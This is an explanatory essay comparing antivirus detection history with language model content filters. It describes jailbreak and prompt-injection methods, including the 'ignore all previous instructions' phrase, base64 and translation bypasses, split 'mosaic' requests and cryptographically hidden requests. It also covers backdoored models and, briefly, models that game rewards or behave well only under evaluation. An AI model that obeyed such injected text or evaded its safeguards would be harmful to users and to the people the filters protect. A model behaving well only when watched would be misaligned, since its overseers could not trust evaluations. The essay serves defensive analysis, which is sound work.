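# What the antivirus arms race predicts for commercial language model content filters

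## Antivirus scanners, language model filters and the comparison between them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to respond to the text it receives. Companies that sell access to these models add filters, components that check what goes into or comes out of the model and block some of it. People who want to get past a filter reword their requests until one gets through, and the companies then adjust the filter. Antivirus vendors have been in a similar cycle since the late 1980s. They detect hostile programs, the programs' writers change them, and the vendors have to detect the new versions. The record of that contest includes methods, failures and arguments about testing, and it may offer hints about what will happen to language model filters. How much of it applies depends on how similar the two kinds of detector are.

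### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. A virus copies itself into other programs, ransomware encrypts the owner's files and demands payment for the key, and a keylogger records passwords as the owner types them. Antivirus software inspects files and running programs and tries to stop the malicious ones. Its methods have accumulated over time, and a modern product combines most of them.

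The oldest detection method is the signature, a stored pattern by which a scanner recognises a known piece of malware. *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, explains that analysts at the vendor run a sample on an isolated machine, note what it does, and pick out a sequence of bytes that seems to occur only in that malware. The sequence goes into a database, and the scanner checks every file that the user opens, saves or downloads against it. Matching takes little computation, is rarely wrong, and identifies exactly which malware is present. But a scanner cannot recognise malware this way until someone has found a sample, analysed it and shipped the signature. Malware authors can also evade a signature by changing the bytes, which polymorphism (automatic change of a program's appearance from copy to copy while its function stays the same) lets them do with little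 effort. The volume of new malware puts further pressure on the method. AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, had 28,613 distinct samples in its collection in 1994 and counted almost 5.5 million new ones in 2007 alone.

Heuristic rules look for suspicious features instead of known bytes. For example, part of a file may be encrypted, or the file may call system functions for capturing keystrokes, hiding windows and opening network connections all at once. Each feature adds to a score, and the scanner flags the file when the total passes a threshold. This can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but legitimate programs share many of the same features. Many legitimate developers compress their software with the same packing tools that malware authors use, so a threshold low enough to catch the malware will also flag some legitimate software. Any detector that relies on a score has this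 tradeoff, including most language model filters.

A scanner can also run the program and watch what it does. Before the real machine runs any of the file, the scanner executes its first instructions in an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor and just enough of an operating system for the program to start. The scanner then checks what the program unpacks into memory and what it tries to do. A sandbox goes further, running the program on a complete isolated machine and logging every file it touches and every connection it attempts. Disguising the code helps the malware author much less against these methods. According to the Rutgers University notes, ransomware still has to find and encrypt files, whatever its bytes look like. But the test is short and artificial, so a program that waits a few hours or checks whether its surroundings look real may pass it.

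The remaining method is to monitor programs on the owner's machine and stop any that behave maliciously, for example by encrypting documents in bulk. By then the malware is already running and may have done some damage. In practice, antivirus products apply the methods in order, starting with those that need the least computation. The product lets through files from publishers it trusts, blocks whatever matches a signature, scores the rest, sends the doubtful ones to a sandbox, and monitors everything that runs.

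### One request through a model's safeguards

The corresponding defenses for a commercial language model are called safeguards, and they consist of refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. All of them are measures against misuse, such as a user asking a chatbot to write a program that encrypts every file on a stranger's computer.

The input filter reads the request first. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. It sorts the filters by technique into fixed rules, statistical classifiers, and language models that judge the text. These techniques are fairly similar to a scanner's. A list of forbidden phrases is a set of signatures. Some filters compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, because one family of automated attacks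 appends gibberish to the request. That is a heuristic rule in the antivirus sense, with the usual limit that it catches attacks that leave gibberish but is little use against fluent ones. OpenAI Moderation and PromptGuard belong to a third type, the guard model, which is a separate language model or classifier trained as a filter. If the input filter blocks the request, the user gets a stock apology and the main model never runs.

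If the request passes, the model itself may still refuse, because its developers have trained it with examples of requests to decline. The refusal comes from the same network that would otherwise write the ransomware, not from a separate filter. This is one reason why a cleverly framed request can sometimes get the model to comply.

If the model complies, an output filter reads the answer. Its advantage over the input filter is that a useful answer has to contain working code however the user phrased the request, unless the user has also persuaded the model to disguise the answer. Its drawback is delay, because chatbots display their replies as they write them, so the filter must either judge unfinished text or hold the reply back.

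Account monitoring comes last and covers many exchanges. Instead of asking for ransomware, our user might ask on Monday how to list the files in a folder, on Tuesday how to encrypt one, and on Wednesday how to delete the originals. Wang and colleagues describe attacks like this, which split a harmful task into less harmful questions, and others that start with an innocent topic and move step by step towards a forbidden one. A filter that checks one message at a time has little evidence of the pattern. A provider that reviews the whole history can spot it and close the account but, like the scanner that watches running programs, may act only after the harm is done.

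To get a harmful answer an attack has to beat every layer that stands in its way. Wang and colleagues write this as a joint condition: the filter must return "allow", and the model's response must still count as harmful. With filters on both sides of the model, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(input filter passes the request) × P(model complies, given that it passed) × P(output filter passes the answer, given both)

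If the three factors were 10%, 20% and 10%, two attacks in a thousand would succeed. Each factor, however, counts only the attacks that got past the earlier layers, and an attack odd enough to get past one filter may get past the next for the same reason. Multiplying rates measured separately for each component can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. It can also underestimate its safety, when a disguise thick enough to get past the filter leaves the model unable to understand the request.

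### Two attackers

One kind of attacker is the user who asks the model for ransomware. The other kind uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, an email or other text that someone's assistant will read, without ever talking to the model directly. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might summarise a message that contains an order to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and carry out the order. The danger grows with agents, which are models that open files, call other programs and act on a user's behalf, because the attacker needs only one wrong action.

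Antivirus software is a closer parallel to filters against prompt injection than to filters against jailbreaks. An antivirus customer typically wants protection from a file that a stranger made. Prompt injection is similar, because the user is the victim and would be glad if the filter worked. In a jailbreak, the user wants the filter to fail, and the people it protects are elsewhere. A closer parallel for that case is the anti-cheat program in a computer game, which polices the person who installed it. Jailbreakers also get better feedback, because they can read the model's reply and try again within a minute, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether they worked.

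### Who runs filters and who sells them

A laboratory that filters its own model receives every request on its own servers, can train the model's refusals and the filters to each catch what the other misses, and can ban users. The buyer of a commercial filter is typically a firm that has built something on another company's model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. The filter sits between the bank's application and the model. It has no access to the model's internals, and its seller cannot retrain the model. Along with general rules, it enforces the bank's own, which might prohibit customer data in prompts and chat about unrelated topics.

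The companies selling language model filters are now largely ones that already sold antivirus software and firewalls. By the autumn of 2025, according to Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, eight large security vendors had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on start-ups that protect corporate AI. Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker, paid the most, $650 million for Protect AI. Its *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) announced in July that the purchase was complete. In August SentinelOne, which scans corporate networks for malware, said it would buy Prompt Security. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) reported an estimated price of $250 million to $300 million, more than ten times what the start-up had raised. On September 16 the firewall maker Check Point agreed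 to buy Lakera, and CrowdStrike, which protects companies' computers against intrusion, agreed to buy Pangea. F5, which delivers and secures web applications, bought CalypsoAI for $180 million.

The acquisitions continued in 2026. Proofpoint (2026), a cybersecurity and compliance company, announced in February that it had acquired Acuvity. In August, Tarre (2026) reported in *Fortinet buys Virtue AI to bolster AI security tools* that Fortinet, another firewall maker, had bought Virtue AI for a sum Fortinet called immaterial to its business. According to Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition*, Virtue AI's filters block jailbreaks, harmful content, sensitive data and vulnerable code in text, images, audio and video.

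Bitdefender, an antivirus maker since the 1990s, launched a free program for Apple computers that monitors AI agents. *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (Sugue, 2026) describes how it stops an agent's unsafe actions before they happen, and *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists prompt injection and unauthorised access to credentials among the things it blocks. This is the behaviour monitoring used in antivirus software, applied to an agent instead of a suspicious program.

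Some specialists remain independent, including HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September 2026, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, doubts that selling prompt-injection detection by itself is a lasting business. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he said such products were "on borrowed time" and would be absorbed into network gateways and the model providers' own filters. His view need not conflict with a Gartner forecast, quoted by Help Net Security, that total spending on the security of AI systems and agents will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion in 2030. Antivirus went through a similar consolidation. Microsoft built a scanner into Windows, and a series of purchases between 2016 and 2022 put Norton,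 Avast, AVG and Avira under one owner.

The sellers themselves compare the filters to their older security products. CrowdStrike (2025) presents the Pangea deal as a way to apply its endpoint detection and response approach to AI. That approach records what happens on each computer so that a security team can react. CrowdStrike also advertises "up to 99% efficacy" against prompt injection and jailbreaks, with a delay under 30 milliseconds, and a footnote attributes both figures to internal tests. Check Point (2025) reports a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5% for Lakera, but doesn't identify a test set for either figure.

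### What the two error rates measure

Figures like these are easy to confuse, so the table shows them as counts for 100,000 hypothetical requests to a filter that performs exactly at the limits in Check Point's announcement. The share of attacks, one request in a hundred, is invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

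The miss rate is the share of attacks that a detector lets through, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 495 out of 99,000, or 0.5%. Neither rate shows how often a block is a mistake, which a blocked user might want to know. The filter blocked 1,475 requests, and about a third of them were harmless. If the traffic contained fewer attacks, a larger share of blocks would be mistakes, even if both rates stayed the same.

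The filter can also be confused with the system around it. Wang and colleagues measure the filter's miss rate, which they call the "Pass Guardrail Rate", separately from the attack success rate, which counts the attacks that draw a harmful response from the filter and model together. If the model refuses nearly everything, the attack success rate can be very low even when the filter misses many attacks. They also measure the extra delay and memory that a filter requires, drawbacks familiar to antivirus customers.

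### Six analogies from computer security

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, January 2025) has already developed the idea that model safety repeats older contests in computing, using six analogies. The paper is about fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to refuse, so it contains little about filters as separate components. It also uses "prompt injection" to mean a user overriding the developer's instructions, where others would mean text planted by an outsider.

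Their first analogy is with memory corruption. Programs in languages such as C keep data and instructions in the same memory, and a bug may let an attacker write past the space that holds the data and take control of the program. A language model likewise receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous string, with no firm boundary between them. From September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models. They conclude that a defender cannot win where data can act as commands, but may be able to avoid the contest by changing the underlying system, as programmers do when they switch to a language like Rust that rules out most such bugs.

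The second compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks that the defender has never seen. A new jailbreak is a few sentences long and bloggers keep lists of working ones, while a new defence takes research and retraining. Williams-King and colleagues argue that the defender will stay behind as long as this holds, and that the remedy is heavy investment up front to raise the attacker's costs. Such investment has to raise the cost to break, which is the money, time or number of attempts an attacker needs to find a working attack.

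Third, they compare refusal training to internet routing, where security also came late. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, but the original protocol cannot check whether these announcements are true. Refusal training comes after the model has learned everything else, and it cannot cover every input. Two small demonstrations support this point. One model refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question was written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Another refused to help break into a car when asked in English and in Japanese, but produced a list beginning with hammers and crowbars when the Japanese question asked for a reply in English.

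These examples are weaker than they look. The first answer, once decoded, is close to nonsense after the word "definitely", as the paper acknowledges. The Japanese sentence asks how to damage a car, not how to get into one. Both show a refusal failing to trigger, as the analogy requires, but neither attacker got the help the refusal was meant to withhold. Similarly, a disguised virus can get past an antivirus scanner but no longer work.

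The other three analogies treat the model itself as the possible adversary, and they bear less on filters. A network operator can attract traffic by announcing a false short route, much as a model can earn a high score by means its developers never intended. Critical software needs formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees about what a program can do. NASA spends about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines to get down to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional code. Only one of the six analogies, the one about tests, involves malware. Some malicious programs look for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard disk, and behave well if they find them. A model might likewise behave well only while somebody is evaluating it.

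Williams-King and colleagues draw two predictions from this. The first is that it will be hard to keep control of models over the long run and to give them rewards that match what people want. The second, the one that matters for filters, is that attackers will keep winning until defences become more principled, because jailbreaks are easy to create and natural language leaves much room for new ones.

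The prediction is reasonable, but it relies on memory safety, zero-day exploits and routing, where the system has a flaw that could in principle be removed. Antivirus software deals with a different problem. A computer running ransomware is doing what it was built to do, which is run programs, so there is no bug to fix, and the defender has to judge which programs to allow. Nobody has found a principled way to avoid that judgement, yet companies have bought scanners for nearly forty years. According to the Rutgers University notes, malware defence aims only to make attacks expensive, slow and risky enough that most attackers look for easier targets. By that standard, "attackers keep winning" is too coarse to be much use to a company choosing a filter, because it doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that takes ten minutes from one that takes a team three months.

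Examining the antivirus record one mechanism at a time allows more specific predictions. The procedure is to take something that happened to scanners, ask what it depended on, predict what should happen to filters if they depend on the same thing, and check that prediction against evidence from 2025 and 2026. For example, signatures work only after somebody has found a first sample, so customers go unprotected in the meantime. A filter that recognises only known jailbreaks should leave a similar gap, measurable as the time between a jailbreak's first use and the day it stops working. If filters stop most new jailbreaks on the first day, the prediction is wrong and the comparison fails for that mechanism. The comparison will probably fail at some points, partly because an antivirus company ships its scanner to every paying customer, including malware authors, while a laboratory can keep its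 filter on its own servers.

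## Why no detector can be perfect

Some language model filters advertise detection rates of 98% or 99%, and a buyer might ask when one will reach 100% without blocking anything harmless. In 1984, before there was much of an antivirus industry, Fred Cohen presented a proof that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. The year before, he had written an experimental virus that gave him full control of a shared computer in all five trials, in under 30 minutes on average. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) contains both the proof and the experiments. Researchers have since proved related theorems about language model filters. Each theorem has assumptions, and a buyer has to know whether they hold for the filter on offer.

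### A program that does the opposite

Cohen counts as a virus any program that can copy itself into others, even if the copies are altered and do no damage. The proof starts by supposing that a perfect detector exists and then derives a contradiction:

1. Call the detector D. Given any program, D finishes in finite time and returns "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it does not.
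2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain it. Let P be a program that begins by running D on P's own code.
3. P then does the opposite of the verdict. If D returns "virus", P exits without infecting anything. If D returns "clean", P infects another program.
4. In the first case P is not a virus, and in the second case it is. D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists.

The argument applies to any detector D, so faster computers and larger collections of samples do not help. A different detector could easily classify P correctly, but someone could then write a new program that that detector gets wrong.

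Cohen's proof uses the same trick as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. That task is called the halting problem, and virus detection is at least as hard. If we take any program that infects nothing and add an instruction at the end to infect a file, the new program is a virus only if the original one stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem.

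Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A computer can, however, answer questions about how the code is written, such as whether a file contains a certain sequence of bytes. This makes signature matching reliable, but containing those bytes is not the same as being a virus.

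Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version for the actions programs take while running, which also covers harmful programs that never finish. They find that running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because the harm might still be to come. Antivirus sandboxes have a milder form of this problem when malware waits a few hours before acting.

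### When the vendor already has the virus

Cohen's theorem rules out a perfect detector for all viruses at once. *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, a 2000 paper by the IBM researchers Chess and White, shows that some individual viruses have no perfect detector either, even when the vendor has a sample, which Cohen had thought was always enough. Chess and White's example is a polymorphic virus with one part that can be replaced by any program. For any proposed detector, some version of the virus contains that detector and, like P, spreads only if the verdict is "clean". The detector is therefore wrong about that version, even if it is allowed to report this virus in programs infected with a different one.

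A vendor can avoid missing this virus by flagging every program built to the same pattern. Some of those programs would never spread, so flagging them is formally a false positive, but Chess and White point out that no user would object. Under the proof, a detector is imperfect if it wrongly flags even one program that could exist, while a false positive matters to a customer only if someone actually has the program on a computer.

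In 2003, Spinellis examined a more realistic case, a known virus of limited length. If such a virus has a finite number of variants, a detector can generate them all and compare each with the suspect file. Detection is then decidable, but it may take far too long.

To prove this, Spinellis designed a virus that carries a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and searches for a combination of values that makes the whole formula true. Each generation of the virus tries the next combination and records whether any has worked so far. A detector shown a copy marked "solved" must decide whether the virus could have produced it, which is possible only if the formula has a solution. A fast and reliable detector would therefore provide a fast way to find out whether such formulas have solutions. That problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods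 for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Here too, a slightly less accurate detector is easy to write. It ignores the "solved" mark and flags every program of that form, and its running time is proportional to the length of the file. Spinellis thought users would accept this. He worried more that, in practice, the patterns common to all copies of a virus would get shorter as viruses varied more, until they turned up in harmless files by chance. An 18-gigabyte disk full of music, for example, probably contains any given sequence of four bytes. The accuracy of a working scanner depends much more on this overlap between harmful and harmless files than on programs like P. The same is probably true of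 filters, because many harmful requests closely resemble ordinary ones.

### Filtering text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. It distinguishes filtering by form, such as checking for words on a list, from filtering by meaning, such as checking whether a text explains how to commit a crime. A word-list filter can be exact, but a filter meant to stop a model from writing malware has to determine from the code what a program does, which is undecidable in general.

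Strictly, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which real computers lack, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also has little bearing on text other than code, since a paragraph about poisons doesn't run the filter on itself and reverse the verdict. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they must assume a reader who has unlimited time and memory and exactly carries out any program encoded in a message. They say their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

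Limiting the length of the output makes an exact filter possible in principle. There are finitely many texts of up to 10,000 characters, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, and a filter that used the list would never be wrong. But nobody could write out the list, because with 100 different characters, the number of possible texts has about 20,000 digits.

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues holds even for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer with any reversible code the user describes, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the user can decode it. For any innocent-looking answer, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. The filter has no information about which codes the user has, so it cannot rule out that any given answer is harmful and must block everything or nothing. A complete list can still exist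 if the forbidden texts are a fixed set, as Amer and colleagues assume. For Glukhov and colleagues, what is forbidden depends on what the user can decode.

This theorem overstates the threat because its proof uses a code chosen to fit the forbidden text, and a user who could choose that code would already have the text. A real attacker needs a code that works for an answer they have not seen. Simple codes, such as shifting every letter along the alphabet, produce gibberish, which a filter can block if its owner is willing to inconvenience people who have a good reason to ask for encoded text. Codes whose output looks like ordinary prose are much harder for the model to use.

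The third argument in *LLM Censorship* is about combining answers, and I think it is the most relevant to commercial filters.

 

An attacker who splits a request for ransomware over three days is using what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Even a filter that judged each answer correctly on its own would not stop it. In the extreme case, the filter allows only two answers, and the attacker extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 questions, and the model would have to reproduce the same text for every question.

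The attacker also has to know how to put the pieces together. Any weapons manual is made of harmless letters, but someone who already knows their order doesn't need the model. How much an attacker gains therefore varies from case to case. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) concludes that tests should measure how much a model's answers help someone infer dangerous information, rather than whether each answer is dangerous. It also warns that proper defences will make the model less useful to ordinary users.

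### A filter with less computing power than the model

Undecidability limits even detectors with unlimited time, and commercial filters have very little time because customers don't want to wait. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked what a filter can miss if it has much less computing time than the model behind it. Antivirus research has a precedent in Yongge Wang's *Using Mobile Agent Results to Create Hard-To-Detect Computer Viruses* (2000). Wang designed viruses that are hard to detect unless a cryptographic assumption fails, and described the results as of theoretical interest only.

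The main theorem of Ball and colleagues assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to create but slow to open. Its creator knows a shortcut, but everyone else has to do a long series of calculations, each of which needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. If the model can take t steps, the filter gets fewer than t<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model could take a trillion steps, the filter would get fewer than a million. Finally, the theorem assumes that innocent requests vary a good deal and that the filter lets nearly all of them through.

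The proof shows how to hide a harmful request in the wording of an innocent one. Anyone who writes a request makes many arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large". In the proof, an encrypted version of the harmful request determines these choices. Decrypting it takes more time than the filter has, so the filter can't distinguish the disguised request from an innocent one. The model has enough time to recover the encrypted text, decrypt it and carry out the harmful request. A filter that blocked disguised requests would have to block innocent ones at almost the same rate.

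Ball and colleagues take a language model and add a special mode that looks for locked messages and obeys them. An ordinary model would not do this, and they admit that the behaviour may seem contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on Gluch's MIT lecture, explain that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. It rules out a fast filter that protects every possible model without looking inside the model. That limit on filters is a bigger problem for a company that sells filters for other companies' models than for a laboratory that trained the model it is protecting.

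The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. The theorem shows only that fast filters fail on some models, which doesn't support such a general rule. But it does identify a real weakness. An attacker may be able to hide a request behind a calculation that the model can do but the filter has no time for. Models that reason for minutes before answering leave more room for this than models that answer at once.

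### Filters that escape the assumptions

A filter with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle, so the main theorem does not cover it. Marinov and Fitzgerald give reasons to doubt that such a filter would be enough. If the filter is as capable as the model and more trustworthy, the company could use it in place of the model. If it isn't more trustworthy, it needs a safeguard of its own, and attackers may find inputs that fool it. The first objection matters less to a company that broadly trusts its model and wants a second check. That company's main obstacle is probably the cost of running two large models on every request.

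A filter with as much computing power as the model can also fail if someone has sabotaged the model. Ball and colleagues prove that when the model and the attacker share a secret key, harmful requests can get past any filter that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows at a manageable rate), even one that takes longer than the model. The proof rests on a weaker cryptographic assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

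The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the output. By the time the model answers, it has already solved the puzzle, and the filter can read the answer if it is in plain language. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, including those that take longer than the model, but it assumes a kind of harm that no efficient check of the answer can reveal. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Ransomware written out in full is closer to that case, although the attacker can still ask for the answer to be encoded or split into pieces.

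These theorems still allow exact control over specific actions. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions perfectly if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. For example, a monitor could prevent an email assistant from sending anything to an outside address, but it could not reliably decide whether a message to a colleague gives away a secret, because that again depends on meaning.

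### Guarantees and error rates

Companies bought virus scanners even though Cohen's proof came before nearly all commercial antivirus software. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Chess and White thought Cohen's theorem was mainly useful in practice because it let researchers dismiss any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown, without studying it. A promise to stop every jailbreak on any model while blocking nothing harmless deserves the same response. The theorems don't rule out a claim of 99% detection, but they provide no evidence for it.

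Amer and colleagues show that if no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, and the model can produce any text, then every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. But those texts may almost never occur. For any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than that share of the output. It passes a finite list of harmless texts that make up nearly all the traffic, and blocks everything else. No general method exists for compiling the list, so the design is impractical, but it shows that undecidability alone does not force a high error rate.

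Low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose that a share α of all uses are attacks, that an attack gets forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and that each success costs at least λ. Then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 were an attack, a fifth of attacks succeeded, and each success cost $1 million, the expected loss would be at least $20 per use, no matter how well the filter handled ordinary traffic. The theorems do not supply σ, or the cost to break, for any real filter, so it has to be measured.

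In the 1987 paper, Cohen had already suggested an imperfect detector that would raise an alarm when rare events passed some threshold. He accepted that it would miss some viruses and flag some harmless programs, as long as it caught a large number of viruses. He also recognized that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

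## Disguised variants, and the move from matching text to checking results

Most virus scanners of the late 1980s relied on signatures, so virus writers could escape them by changing the bytes and had little need to worry about thresholds. Antivirus vendors eventually stopped trying to list every version of a virus and began checking what a program turned into once it was running. If language model filters are in a similar position, a filter that reacts to the wording of a request should fail quickly, and one that checks what the model is about to deliver should last longer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its own filters since January 2025 to test this prediction.

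### How viruses changed their appearance

Nachenberg, an engineer at Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, describes the early history in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). The first scanners searched whole files for signatures, which was slow on the computers of the time. Most viruses were shorter than four kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the file they infected, so vendors saved time by scanning only those parts. Later scanners went straight to the first instruction a program would run, because nearly all viruses took control there.

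Virus writers responded with the encrypted virus, which has a scrambled body and a short routine that decrypts it when the program starts. Each new copy uses a different key, so a signature taken from the body of one copy doesn't match the next. But the decryption routine stays the same, so vendors began taking signatures from the routine instead. Most routines had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes or a few more, and signatures that short sometimes turned up in harmless programs. So when a scanner found a match, it also tried to break the encryption, which was often simple, and checked for the virus underneath.

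Virus writers then began to vary the decryption routine as well. Mark Washburn did this in 1990 with the 1260 virus, which was based on the older Vienna virus. Whale, from the same year, used one of a few dozen ready-made routines, so a vendor could still write a signature for each. In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other writers could add to their own viruses to generate new decryption routines. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different routines.

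A mutation engine makes small changes to a program that don't affect its result. The course notes from Rutgers University list several, such as inserting instructions that do nothing, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. For example, a program can set a number to zero by storing a zero or by subtracting the number from itself.

Suppose that a routine has six features that vary independently and that each has ten interchangeable forms. The number of versions is

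10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10<sup>6</sup> = 1,000,000

A vendor that stores an exact signature for each version needs a million signatures, or ten million if the virus writer adds a seventh feature. But if the scanner first converts every form to a standard one, the vendor needs only 6 × 10 = 60 conversion rules and a single signature to catch all million versions. The seventh feature adds just ten more rules.

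Metamorphic malware is harder to detect because it has no fixed code under the disguise. It rewrites all its code for each copy, adding and removing functions and changing the order they run in. Two copies may therefore have no long sequence of bytes in common, even in memory, so a scanner has to recognise what the program does.

Other malware authors moved the mutation engine from the victim's computer to a web server. The server can repackage the same malicious program for every download, so each victim gets a unique file. Antivirus vendors never get a copy of the engine to study, and the server's operator can change it whenever scanners start to catch its output.

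### Letting the virus remove its own disguise

At first, vendors wrote a separate detection program for each difficult polymorphic virus. According to a 1996 Symantec white paper, this work took days or months per virus. The programs slowed the scanner and often raised false alarms, because the routines a good mutation engine produced could look a lot like parts of legitimate software.

A better method, generic decryption, relies on the fact that a polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything. Nachenberg describes how it works:

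1. The scanner loads the suspect file into an emulator, where the program cannot harm the real machine.
2. The emulator runs the program from its first instruction. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, its decryption routine starts to unscramble the body.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of the emulator's memory that the program has changed, using ordinary signatures.
4. If the body of a known virus has appeared there, the scanner identifies it. If not, a control module decides whether to continue or give up.

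The virus decrypts itself, so the scanner doesn't need to know the key or the method. An analyst could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours, although the virus's author might have spent weeks or months on the mutation engine.

The main difficulty is deciding when to stop emulating a program. Most files are clean, and a clean program looks the same as a virus that hasn't decrypted itself yet. Nachenberg compares this to the halting problem, which also underlies the proofs that no detector can be perfect. Five minutes of emulation per program would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but customers would not wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could evade detection by starting with a longer series of do-nothing instructions. *EMULATORS for Generic Decryptors*, an article on building such scanners, estimates that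 running a program to the end would take hours. One rule it suggests is to stop when the program writes to the screen, because viruses rarely do that before decrypting themselves.

The emulator also has to be realistic. If a program asks for keyboard input, the emulator has to simulate a keypress. A virus written for the 80286 processor might fail to decrypt itself in an emulator of the later 80486, and so escape detection while still infecting older computers. But emulating each file on some 20 types of processor would have made the scanner too slow to use. Modern malware deliberately looks for differences between the emulator and a real user's computer. The Rutgers University notes describe programs that time certain operations, which may be slower on a busy analysis server, and programs that do nothing until a user has clicked through several dialog boxes.

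Generic decryption made shuffling instructions pointless, so attackers had to write viruses that the emulator could not run or that took too long to emulate. Nachenberg warned that such viruses might be no harder to write than the existing ones.

### From bytes to wording

A request to a chatbot can vary in the same way as a decryption routine. A request with six phrases that can each be worded ten ways has a million versions, even before anyone translates it or puts it inside a story. A list of forbidden phrases should therefore fail almost immediately. A guard model that reads the request should do better because it has learned to ignore many differences in wording, much like the scanner with 60 conversion rules. But it has to work out what a disguised request means by itself, and it is often smaller than the model it protects.

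An output filter can leave the work of undoing a disguise to the main model, which has to understand a disguised request to answer it. A virus removed its disguise inside the emulator, where the scanner could check the result, but a jailbreaker can have the model disguise its answer too. Attackers will probably do this in response to output filters, and the company will then need a filter with enough context to recognize a disguised answer. It will probably also face a higher computing bill, as antivirus vendors did with emulation.

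### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both filters are language models with additional training. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. For example, the list for chemical weapons prohibits help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals but permits questions about household chemicals and school chemistry.

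Most of the training data is synthetic. A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests and answers for each category on the list. Automated steps then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply harmless requests so that the filters also learn what to let through. Training on many disguised versions of a request taught the filters, to some extent, to ignore the disguise. The filters generally became more robust as Sharma and colleagues added kinds of disguise, used more data and made the classifiers larger.

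The input filter also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. Antivirus vendors did something similar when they took signatures from viruses' decryption routines. The filter can recognise the instructions for hiding content even if it can't read the hidden content itself.

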